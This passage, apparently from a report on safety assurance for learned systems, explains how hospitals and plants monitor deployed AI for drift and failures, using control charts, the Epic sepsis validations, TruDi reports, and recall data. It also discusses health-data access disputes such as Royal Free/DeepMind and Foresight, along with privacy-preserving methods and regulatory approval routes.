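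Organisations can automate routine work and still keep people in practice. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off and measuring staff performance separately with and without it. A plant that ran manually for one eight-hour shift every four weeks would give up only about 1.2% of the controller's operating time. In a hospital, switching off a system that helps would expose patients to worse care, so some of this practice should be simulated. Trainers could also include unsafe recommendations in the simulations and count how many the staff stop.

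## How do hospitals and plants notice that a system is failing?

A doctor or operator may catch a single bad recommendation, but spotting a gradual decline requires comparing many cases. If a system that used to miss one case of sepsis in five starts missing one in three, a doctor who sees a few such patients a month is unlikely to notice. Somebody has to record what the system does and check the records for changes. Makers seldom plan for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

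### What to record

A hospital or plant can monitor the system's inputs, its outputs, how often people override it, and the outcomes. Inputs are available immediately, but a change in them may be harmless. Outcomes matter most, but they are usually the last to become available.

A plant can check many inputs against physics. If 40 litres a second flow into the tank described in the first section and 20 flow out, the level should rise by a centimetre a second. If the gauge shows no change after a minute, it is off by 60 centimetres, and a simple program can raise an alarm. Even a slow check of this kind could have given a useful warning at Buncefield.

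Hospitals have no such equation for a patient, so they depend more on good records. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard log called MedLog. Each time a model runs, MedLog stores the model's version, inputs and output, and later adds the staff's response and the patient's outcome if available. The University Hospital of Bern used MedLog for 114 days to monitor BEACON, which warns intensive care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure.

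Staff had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, and patients who stayed stable set off about as many in that hour as patients who later deteriorated. These early alarms did little to help doctors identify who would deteriorate, so the hospital stopped sending alarms during the first hour.

The log also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside could have seen. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, BEACON's risk estimates fell as their last laboratory results got older. It rated a patient who had not been tested for a day as safer than one with fresh results. Staff complaints can alert a hospital to excessive alarms, but they are unlikely to expose this kind of fault because staff don't know that an alarm should have sounded.

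Hospitals can easily count how often doctors override a system's advice, but changes in that rate are hard to interpret. Doctors may reject more advice because it has got worse, or because the ward has new doctors or unusual patients. If they reject less, the advice may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it. Random audits help because they include cases that nobody had thought to question. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes such audits for AI "judges", models that grade the output of other clinical systems. Clinicians would review a random sample and chart how often they disagree with the judge.

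### Control charts

A control chart tracks a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure departs from normal by more than chance would easily explain. Factories used such charts long before hospitals did.

If a model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, falls from 80% to 65%, a hospital with 50 true cases a month will have about 33 of them caught instead of 40. A model with 80% sensitivity would catch 33 or fewer in only about one month in 70, so the drop is clear within a month. In a hospital with five true cases a month, the expected number caught falls from 4 to about 3. A model with 80% sensitivity would catch three or fewer in more than a quarter of months, so a single month that low is very weak evidence of a decline. This hospital needs about ten months to collect 50 cases. At either hospital, the less sensitive model would miss seven or eight additional cases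 for every 50 true cases.

Waiting for a batch of 50 cases is wasteful if the evidence is already strong after 30. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates a running score S after every case:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + w)

For a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65%, w is +0.56 for a missed case and −0.21 for a caught one. These are the natural logarithms of 0.35/0.20 and 0.65/0.80, the ratios of each result's probability at 65% sensitivity to its probability at 80%. In a normal month at the larger hospital, 10 misses add 5.6 and 40 catches subtract 8.4, so the score keeps returning to zero. After the decline, a typical month adds about 3 points.

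Someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. With a threshold of 3, the chart detects this decline after roughly 40 cases on average, but gives a false alarm about every 450 cases, which is every nine months at the larger hospital. A threshold of 6 reduces false alarms to fewer than one a decade but roughly doubles the delay. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests such charts on artificial drift in clinical risk models, recommends no default. The right threshold depends on how much harm a delay would do and how much work a false alarm would cause. The paper also warns that the average delay can make a high threshold look better than it is, because it leaves out declines the chart never detects. If a chart detects five declines after a month each and misses five others completely, its average delay is still one month.

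The same method can check whether a model's probabilities are right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the example of a factory model that predicts how likely each part is to fail inspection. If the factory changes material suppliers, parts with a predicted 5% risk might start failing 10% of the time. The proposed chart adds up these discrepancies until they pass a limit.

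### Tests that don't wait for outcomes

Charts that track a model's accuracy can be updated only once it is known which predictions were right. A drift test can run earlier because it only compares recent data with older data. One common version, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 30% of last year's patients were under 50, compared with 45% of this month's, and the gap is largest at that age. The test then measures a gap of 15 points. With 100 patients in each group, it would not count this as a change, because chance alone could plausibly produce gaps of up to about 19 points. With 1,000 in each group, that limit falls to about 6 points, so the test would count the same gap as a change.

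Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because the hospital admits older patients. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the same inputs predict a different outcome, perhaps because a new treatment has made a test result less dangerous. A test on inputs alone can't detect concept drift, because the inputs haven't changed.

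Inputs can also change without making the model noticeably worse. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario and a model trained to detect 14 conditions. When COVID-19 arrived, the model's overall accuracy stayed almost the same, but a test on the images and the model's outputs detected that the data had changed. The test needed large samples. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, it could detect a 40% increase with samples of 4,000 X-rays but could not detect any increase with samples of 500. A large hospital group takes 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small provider may need months to take that many.

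Average accuracy can hide harm to particular groups of patients. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from seven Toronto hospitals to test a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. At one hospital, a change in how often doctors ordered a blood test for heart failure coincided with a 0.26 drop in AUROC for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Upgrading another heart test to a more sensitive version caused no detectable data shift, so the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effect.

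The length of the period compared also affects whether a shift is detected. Subasri and colleagues found no overall shift when they compared the whole pandemic with earlier years, but with a 14-day moving window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

A drift alarm is a reason to check the model's accuracy, but it doesn't by itself show that patients are at risk. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* examines what has changed when monitors disagree, and what action that change justifies.

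### Late outcomes and prevented ones

The AI Clinician's reward depended on whether patients were alive after 90 days. If such a system began to fail on 1 January, the hospital would not have complete results for January's patients until the beginning of May. Faster measures, such as blood pressure an hour after a dose, would be available in time but might not predict survival well. Hospitals never learn some outcomes, because patients move away or because confirming a diagnosis would require an expensive specialist review.

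A harder problem is that a correct alert can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. For example, a model might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and miss another 10 who do deteriorate. It has caught 40 of 50 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The hospital's records now show 30 patients who deteriorated, 20 of them with an alert, so sensitivity appears to be 67%. This drop looks almost exactly like the real decline in the control-chart example, although the model is no less accurate and its alerts helped 20 patients.

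Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show in simulations that this bias grows as a model becomes more useful. In one set of simulations, the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points and the model's apparent sensitivity was about 40% too low. A hospital that relied on such a figure might switch off a tool that was saving lives.

Their remedy is to estimate how many events the alerts prevented and add them back:

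sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (observed cases + prevented cases)

In the example this gives 1 − 10/(30 + 20), or 80%. But the hospital can't observe the 20 prevented cases, so it has to estimate them from how well the treatment works. An estimate of 10 would give 75%. The estimate can suffer from the same hidden confounding as off-policy evaluation. The method also covers only models that make a single yes-or-no prediction for each patient, so it can't yet monitor a system that adjusts a dose throughout the day.

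Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would give a clearer answer, but this is hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts, because the patients without them may get worse care.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform poorly from the start, and a chart that tracks only change won't reveal this. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

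Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. Doctors had often recognised the illness anyway, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

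Part of the disagreement with Epic was over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise and don't match what matters to patients. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations of the original model with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

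In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It did better than the original at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But to catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or give staff too many alerts. Even with the right thresholds, 74% to 87% of patients with alerts did not have sepsis.

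The new figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to do both. An alert may then be counted as correct partly because of the treatment it prompted, which is the opposite of the bias Ansari and colleagues describe. The effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis was about as common after the new version was introduced as before.

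Replacing a weak model also takes a long time. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version, according to Epic.

### TruDi and the recall records

Hospitals, manufacturers and patients can also report individual incidents. One set of reports concerns TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since.

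At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and the system or its AI.

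The reports are not enough to establish whether the software update caused the alleged errors. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the alleged errors concern the position of the instruments, which may depend on other parts of the system. The update could still be responsible, since an update can disturb functions it wasn't meant to change. To find out, investigators would need to run the old and new software on recorded data from the same operations.

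The TruDi reports are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how many injuries occur per operation. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the risk in each operation stayed the same. Ten injuries would be 1% of 1,000 operations but only 0.01% of 100,000. Ten may also be too low, because many incidents go unreported, or too high, if some of the injuries were unrelated to the device. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review, finds that such reports are generally low-quality evidence, useful for spotting trends and suggesting hypotheses.

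Recalls are better documented because a maker or regulator has decided that a product needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route.

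The 43% is a share of recalls, not a failure rate for devices, and 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year. There were also fewer than 182 separate problems, because a single recall that covers several devices counts once for each. A device that contains AI can also have faults in its other parts. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, but 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which seem less likely to come from a learned model.

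Devices with no reported clinical validation had higher odds of a recall (odds ratio 2.8, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Weak testing may have let faults through, though the makers of these devices may also differ in other ways. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Their products may also be more widely used, so more people could find a fault. A recall can also show that monitoring works, since a device that nobody checks may never be recalled.

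### ECRI's work with the FDA

ECRI, a US non-profit that tests medical devices, is trying to collect better evidence. In August 2026 it extended its long-standing network for reporting device problems to cover AI. ECRI (2026) also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The survey is too small to estimate how often AI makes errors, but it suggests that many people responsible for quality and safety don't know whether they have seen one.

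ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced a contract with the FDA in November 2026. Under it, ECRI will analyse 12 months of data on how AI devices perform in US hospitals, publish the results on public dashboards, and test some devices itself. Combining data from several hospitals could reveal problems that a single hospital has too few cases to detect, though it might hide a fault that occurs at only one of them. ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so there are no results yet. The project's value will depend on how much outcome data the hospitals can share.

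The FDA is also funding a test platform at the University of Maryland, where researchers will use nearly 6,000 patient records to look for the conditions in which AI fails to detect blood clots in the lungs (Holland, 2026, *UMD Computer Scientists Receive 2 Federal Awards*). These projects are part of a wider change. During 2026, regulators in the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI to systems already in everyday use (Harvey, 2026, *Sharp focus*).

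### Who may switch it off

Detecting a fault helps only if somebody can act on it. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before buying a device, who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between overriding the device in one case, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use. A nurse who sees a dosing system leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated at night can call a doctor about that patient. If the fault affects every patient on the ward, someone on duty must also be able to stop the system for all of them.

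Agreeing on limits in advance makes failures easier to notice. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends one threshold that triggers an investigation and another that can suspend the system. It also recommends new tests, where necessary, before anyone switches the system back on. It advises against automatic retraining because staff should find the cause first. If the cause is a broken sensor, retraining on its readings would teach the model to accept them.

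Switching a system off can be dangerous too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that a faulty judge may still be blocking some unsafe outputs, so the hospital should check that its fallback works before switching the judge off. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients.

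### Incident records from plants

Plants learn most results sooner than hospitals do. A tank's level shows within seconds whether the controller is working. But serious accidents are too rare to track on a control chart, so a plant has to count the events that come before them. In the tank's safety case, one trip of the float switch a year meant about one overflow a century. If the switch starts tripping once a month, the tank will overflow about every eight years. Counting switch trips would reveal the change within a few months, while the first overflow would probably take years to happen. A safety filter should likewise log every action it changes, so that the plant can count those too.

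Plants also have the problem of prevented outcomes. The better the interlocks and filters are at preventing accidents, the less operators can learn about the controller from the accident record.

An industrial incident database with no entries about learned controllers would be weak evidence that they are safe. Suppose 20 plants had each run a learned controller for two years and the database contained no accidents. By the rule of three, those 40 plant-years could not rule out one accident every 13 years at each plant. If only a third of accidents reached the database, they could not rule out one every four or five years. The lack of entries would be stronger evidence about large explosions, which are hard to hide, than about spills and near misses.

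A search could also miss relevant accidents. If a learned controller had been filling the tank at Buncefield, the gauge and the switch would still have failed, and a short entry might have mentioned only those. An entry that did name a learned controller would not prove that the controller caused the accident, for the same reasons as with TruDi. To be useful, a report would have to state whether a learned controller was in control, which version it was, what readings it received and what commands it sent. Investigators could calculate an accident rate only if plants also disclosed how many hours their learned controllers had run.

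## Who may see the data needed to build, test and monitor these systems?

Incident reports and monitoring logs contain sensitive data. Patients expect hospitals to keep their records confidential, and plants have reasons to keep their data secret too. Yet safety work can require more data than ordinary operation does. For example, someone checking whether a dosing system fails patients with kidney disease has to know which past patients had it, what doses they received and what happened to them. Hospitals and plants can do much of this work without giving outsiders copies of the raw data, but most ways of protecting the data also remove some of the evidence.

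### A safety test at the Royal Free

In 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, gave Google DeepMind about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). According to Hogan Lovells' *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR’s Lens*, the developers built the app with synthetic data, so that phase raised no privacy problem. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that DeepMind began processing real records on 18 November 2015 to test whether the app was clinically safe.

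Streams applied a fixed NHS formula to blood-test results and did not use machine learning. *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017) describes AI-powered alerts as something the app was designed to be ready for. But a machine-learning system would need the same kind of test, so the dispute that followed matters for such systems too.

The trust relied on implied consent for direct care. When a GP refers a patient to a surgeon, the GP can send the patient's history without asking for formal consent, because the patient would expect it. The Royal Free argued that testing Streams was also direct care. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, disagreed. A patient who had come to the emergency department with a broken wrist four years earlier got no treatment from the test, and had no reason to expect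 a technology company to use the record to try out an app.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, ruled against the Royal Free trust in July 2017. It found that the trust had not told patients enough for them to object, and had not shown that the test needed 1.6 million records. The agreement with DeepMind also did too little to limit the data and their use, and nobody had assessed the effect on privacy before the project began. The ICO imposed no fine, but had the trust sign an undertaking to correct these faults and let Streams continue in the meantime.

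The trust could have calculated how many records it needed for testing. Suppose one patient in 50 has a kidney injury, and the testers want to show that the app misses fewer than one injury in 1,000. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 injuries without a miss, so 150,000 records would be enough. With 1.6 million records and no misses, they could show that the app misses fewer than about one injury in 10,000. A hospital might want that much assurance, but it would have to explain why. The live app also showed clinicians a patient's earlier conditions, which justifies holding records on anyone who might be admitted, but only once the app is in use.

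The ruling was against the hospital because it was the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. DeepMind was a data processor, which may act only on the controller's instructions. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* calls DeepMind's involvement a red herring, because most of the faults would have been the same if the hospital had tested the app alone. This is right about the missing information and the lack of a legal basis, but less convincing about patients' expectations, since the ICO specifically mentioned access by a third party. Suleyman and King, writing for DeepMind, also admit they underestimated people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health.

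Andrew Prismall, a former patient, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million people in the records. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in December 2024. Because it was a single claim for everyone, it could rely only on facts that were true of all of them, and some of their records contained too little private information to support a claim. The courts therefore did not decide whether DeepMind had wronged any particular patient.

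None of this prohibits testing on real records. Hogan Lovells notes that the ICO left the question open and told the trust to consider it in an impact assessment. But hospitals have a duty under DCB0160 to check a system's safety before using it, and they can't treat that checking as care. The GDPR, which replaced the old law in 2018, also stops public hospitals from relying on "legitimate interests" to use data in their public tasks. They need a basis in legislation or, less plausibly, consent that patients feel free to refuse.

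### A model trained on 57 million people

Foresight, a generative model, has raised the same questions on a much larger scale. It reads a patient's history as a series of events and predicts the next one, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says researchers at two London universities trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Foresight doesn't set doses, but developers could use a collection like this to build or test a system that does.

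Some of the data came from GP records that NHS England had collected for Covid research. The project's public entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, describes a model of patients' histories across the pandemic. The launch announcement, King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), referred more broadly to transforming patient care. Within a month, a joint committee of the two main GP bodies said that nobody had told it about this use of the data. It asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause it while its data protection officer investigated, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025).

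NHS England said that a group of GP representatives had reviewed the data-sharing agreement. In a complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the campaign group medConfidential replied that those reviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before work on Foresight began in 2023. It found no mention of Foresight in the GP group's minutes. Both organisations may be right, because the agreement covered a whole programme of Covid research. The charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) ran that programme and approved individual projects through its own board.

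Foresight was still paused after its researchers posted a preprint in August 2026. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes the preprint as saying that, before the pause, the team had trained several versions and measured their accuracy on a test set, but had not yet asked to export the aggregate results. medConfidential also says the ICO considered NHS England, not HDR UK, the data controller and accepted that the project had a Covid purpose. medConfidential is openly hostile to the project, and little else about the ICO's conclusions is public. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England on the subject.

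The pause limits safety evidence as well as research. NHS England says in its case study that Foresight demonstrates significant potential benefits, but without the results outsiders cannot judge how accurate it is, or for which patients. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the researchers have not submitted the project for approval since the pause, so NHS England may not be solely responsible for the delay.

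GPs have supported other uses of the same kind of records. Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reports that the British Medical Association backed the extension of OpenSAFELY, a research platform built during the pandemic, to subjects other than Covid. Researchers write their programs using dummy records, and the platform runs them on the real records and returns checked results. The government has also opened the Covid-era GP data to approved studies whose participants gave explicit consent. *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (Gray, 2026) lists three studies that were applying, including UK Biobank. This route wouldn't help Foresight, because 57 million people haven't given consent.

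GPs may lose influence. Each practice is the data controller for its own patients' records, but a Health Bill introduced in May 2026 proposes a single record for each patient. Ali (2026) warns in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that the Bill would shift control from clinicians to politicians.

### Removing names is not enough

NHS England pseudonymised records by replacing names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code. The rest of each record stays linked, so recognising one event can reveal everything else. medConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children. About 1,500 women give birth in England on a typical day. If each had a second child on any of 1,000 later days, only one or two would share both dates, and a third date would almost always single out one woman. A neighbour who knew the children's birthdays could find her whole medical history. ICO guidance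 therefore treats pseudonymised records as personal data.

A trained model can also reveal something about its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker gives the model a patient's record and judges from the model's confidence whether the record was in the training set. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) finds that this effect extends to the same patient's later records, even when the patient's health has changed. A model trained on someone's records from a healthy period might recognise the person later and underestimate a new illness, so contributing data could lead to worse diagnoses for that person.

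To check for this, testers would have to compare errors for people whose records were in the training data with errors for people whose records weren't. They would need to keep a list of whose records were used, and that list is itself sensitive. If a model was trained on the records of nearly everyone in a country, they could make the comparison only if the developers had left some patients' records out.

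### Ways to limit access

Synthetic data let developers work without real records. A program learns the patterns in a real data set, or an engineer specifies them, and the computer generates imaginary patients to match. These patients can show that an app accepts the right units and displays results properly, but they can't reveal a danger that was missing from the original data. If a drug reaction affects one patient in 20,000 and the generator learned from 10,000 patients, there is a 61% chance that none of them had the reaction. In that case, generating a million imaginary patients won't add it. A generator that copies real patients more closely preserves more rare cases, but also makes real patients easier to recognise.

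In a secure data environment, real records stay on a protected computer system and approved researchers analyse them there. The steps are roughly the same everywhere. A researcher describes the project and the data it needs, a committee decides whether to approve it, the researcher works inside the environment, and staff check any results before they leave. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used such an environment to test a language model on records from Cheshire and Merseyside. The collection covered more than 2.1 million adults, far more than most hospitals could offer.

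Those records contained coded entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, but no free-text notes. If a doctor had written that a patient understood the risk and wanted to stay on a drug, the testers couldn't see it and might have counted a reasonable prescription as an error. Access also lasted only five months, from June to November 2025, which is enough for a test but too short for monitoring, which has to continue as long as the system is in use.

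The checks on results can hide rare failures. Staff often withhold small counts, because a table showing one patient of a certain age with a certain disease may identify that patient. If the minimum is ten, a tester who finds that a system underdosed four patients with a rare disease can't publish the number. An environment used for safety work therefore needs to give testers a confidential way to warn the hospitals and the system's maker.

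medConfidential argues that researchers can do all the abstract testing for clinical safety inside the environment, and that only the resulting knowledge should leave, because a large model may contain patient data. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher whom ZME Science quotes, also thinks such models should stay under strict NHS control. This works for tests on past records, with the weaknesses that off-policy evaluation has. A silent trial is harder, because it needs live data from a ward. Either the model has to leave the environment or the ward's data have to reach it quickly enough to be useful.

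Federated training sends the model to the data instead. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and returns only the copy's adjustable numbers. A central computer averages them and sends the result back for another round:

w = Σ (nₖ / N) wₖ

Here wₖ is a number from hospital k's copy of the model, nₖ is that hospital's number of patients, and N is the total number of patients. If a hospital with 9,000 patients returns 0.50 and one with 1,000 returns 0.90, the weighted average is 0.54. The small hospital has little influence, so the shared model may suit its patients badly. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) applies federated training to models of health records.

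Nobody in a federated project can look at all the records together, so faults in the data are harder to find. For example, laboratories report creatinine, the usual blood marker of kidney function, in two units that differ by a factor of 88. A hospital that used the wrong unit would stand out in pooled records, but in federated training the central team sees only a slightly odd set of numbers from that hospital. These numbers can also leak information about patients. Adding random noise to them reduces the leak, but tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups.

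Access committees protect patients from uses of their data they wouldn't expect, and the Foresight dispute suggests that they can find real problems. According to medConfidential, NHS England's advisory group did not at first support most of the other projects that HDR UK had approved and that were waiting to start. But committees also delay work and restrict data to a fixed purpose, and investigators often don't know in advance what they need. At Bern, staff had complained about too many alarms, but investigators also found from the log that BEACON underestimated the risk of patients with old laboratory results. If a committee had approved the log only for counting alarms, they might have needed separate approval for that second analysis.

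Patients who opt out of sharing their data may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have a stigmatised illness, and 40% of them opt out, compared with 5% of everyone else. The illness then appears in 0.63% of the remaining records instead of 1%. If a system makes no errors in the 600 remaining cases, testers can rule out only error rates above 0.5%. With all 1,000 cases, they could rule out rates above 0.3%. Collecting more records elsewhere would restore the number of cases, but it wouldn't show how the system treats the kind of person who opts out.

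Partial opt-outs can also introduce errors into a model. ZME Science reports that Foresight excluded the GP records of people who had declined to share them, but that the opt-out did not cover other sources, such as hospital visits. If only a person's GP records are missing, a model could treat the gap as a sign of good health. People also can't opt out of a model once it has been trained, because its developers can't simply delete one person's influence on it.

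The EU has combined several of these protections in the European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025. Each country will have a body that grants permits to use health data for listed purposes, which include training and testing algorithms for medical devices. Permit holders will work in secure environments and may take out only anonymous results. Patients will be able to opt out, with some exceptions for public bodies. These rules will apply to most kinds of data from March 2029, so they can't yet help anyone test a system. They could eventually let a maker test one product on data from patients in several countries, which would provide better evidence about distribution shift than one hospital's records.

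### Why plants keep their data secret

A plant's records contain fewer personal details, but rivals and attackers can use them. If the draw-off from the tank described in the first section rises sharply, a rival can infer that the plant has added a production line. An attacker would be more interested in the safety case, which gives the level that trips the float switch and how long the valve takes to close. An independent reviewer needs the same facts to decide whether the tank is safe.

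The guidance from CISA and its partners divides this data by how long it stays useful. Network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information remain valuable to attackers for years. Pressure, temperature and flow readings usually lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them can retain traces for longer. Combining data from many sites also helps an attacker plan a more precise attack.

CISA advises owners to find out where their data are stored and how vendors use them, particularly if a vendor has remote or overseas access. The contract should say whether the vendor may train models on the data and require the vendor to report any sign that its AI could give improper advice. A company based abroad may have to obey its own government's demands for data, which is a concern for hospitals too. Ali points out that US law can compel American companies to hand over data they store in Britain.

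Strict limits on how vendors use plant data can also reduce safety. A vendor that sees data from ten plants could notice a fault that each plant encounters only once in ten years. If every contract forbids the vendor from keeping or comparing the data, each plant has to discover the fault for itself. Plants could instead share short incident reports that leave out production figures.

CISA also recommends that plants push data out, so that a vendor needs no standing access to the plant's control network. A computer inside the plant opens a connection and sends a copy of the readings to a server outside. The vendor reads the copy, and the firewall blocks any connection that starts from outside. An intruder who takes over the vendor's server can steal the copied readings but can't use that server to log in to the valve controller.

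This arrangement suits monitoring and advice, because neither needs a direct route back to the equipment. Closed-loop control from the cloud, like Google's cooling system, also has to send commands back. The plant's computer can collect them through a connection it opens itself, but a false command could arrive the same way, so the plant still has to check each one locally. CISA suggests asking whether the vendor's system can run on site. Running it there removes the route from the cloud, but the plant then has to maintain the software, and the vendor is less likely to notice if it is failing.

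Sometimes only the vendor has the data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, entitles the owner or renter of a connected machine to get the data that its use generates and to have the maker pass them to a third party. A plant could therefore have a compressor's readings sent to an independent tester, and a hospital could do the same with an infusion pump's. The maker can insist that trade secrets be protected, and may refuse in exceptional cases if disclosure would probably cause it serious economic damage.

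The right covers readings and the information needed to interpret them, but generally not what the maker's software infers from them. It may therefore not cover a learned controller's confidence estimates or its predictions for the actions it rejected. A plant operator that wants these for an investigation should ask for them in the purchase contract.

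## What do regulators require before and after a learned system is put into use?

Hospitals and plants can settle some safety questions in a purchase contract, but the law sets minimum requirements. The maker of a medical device usually has to satisfy a regulator or an outside assessor before selling it, and has further duties afterwards. Industrial controllers often need no such approval, so the plant's owner has to judge whether they are safe.

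Regulators approve a particular version of a device for a particular use. Like a safety case, that approval can go out of date when the maker retrains the model or the hospital's patients change. Requiring a new approval for every retrained model would keep the tests up to date, but it would also encourage makers to leave outdated models in use.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Its head, Lawrence Tallon, told the BBC that Britain's rules developed around products such as hip replacements and stethoscopes. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* quotes him as saying of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift".

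### Clearance and planned changes in the United States

Most AI medical devices in the US reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show, often without a clinical trial, that its device has the same intended use as one already on sale and is at least as safe and effective. The earlier device may have been cleared the same way, so possibly neither has been through a trial. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires much more evidence.

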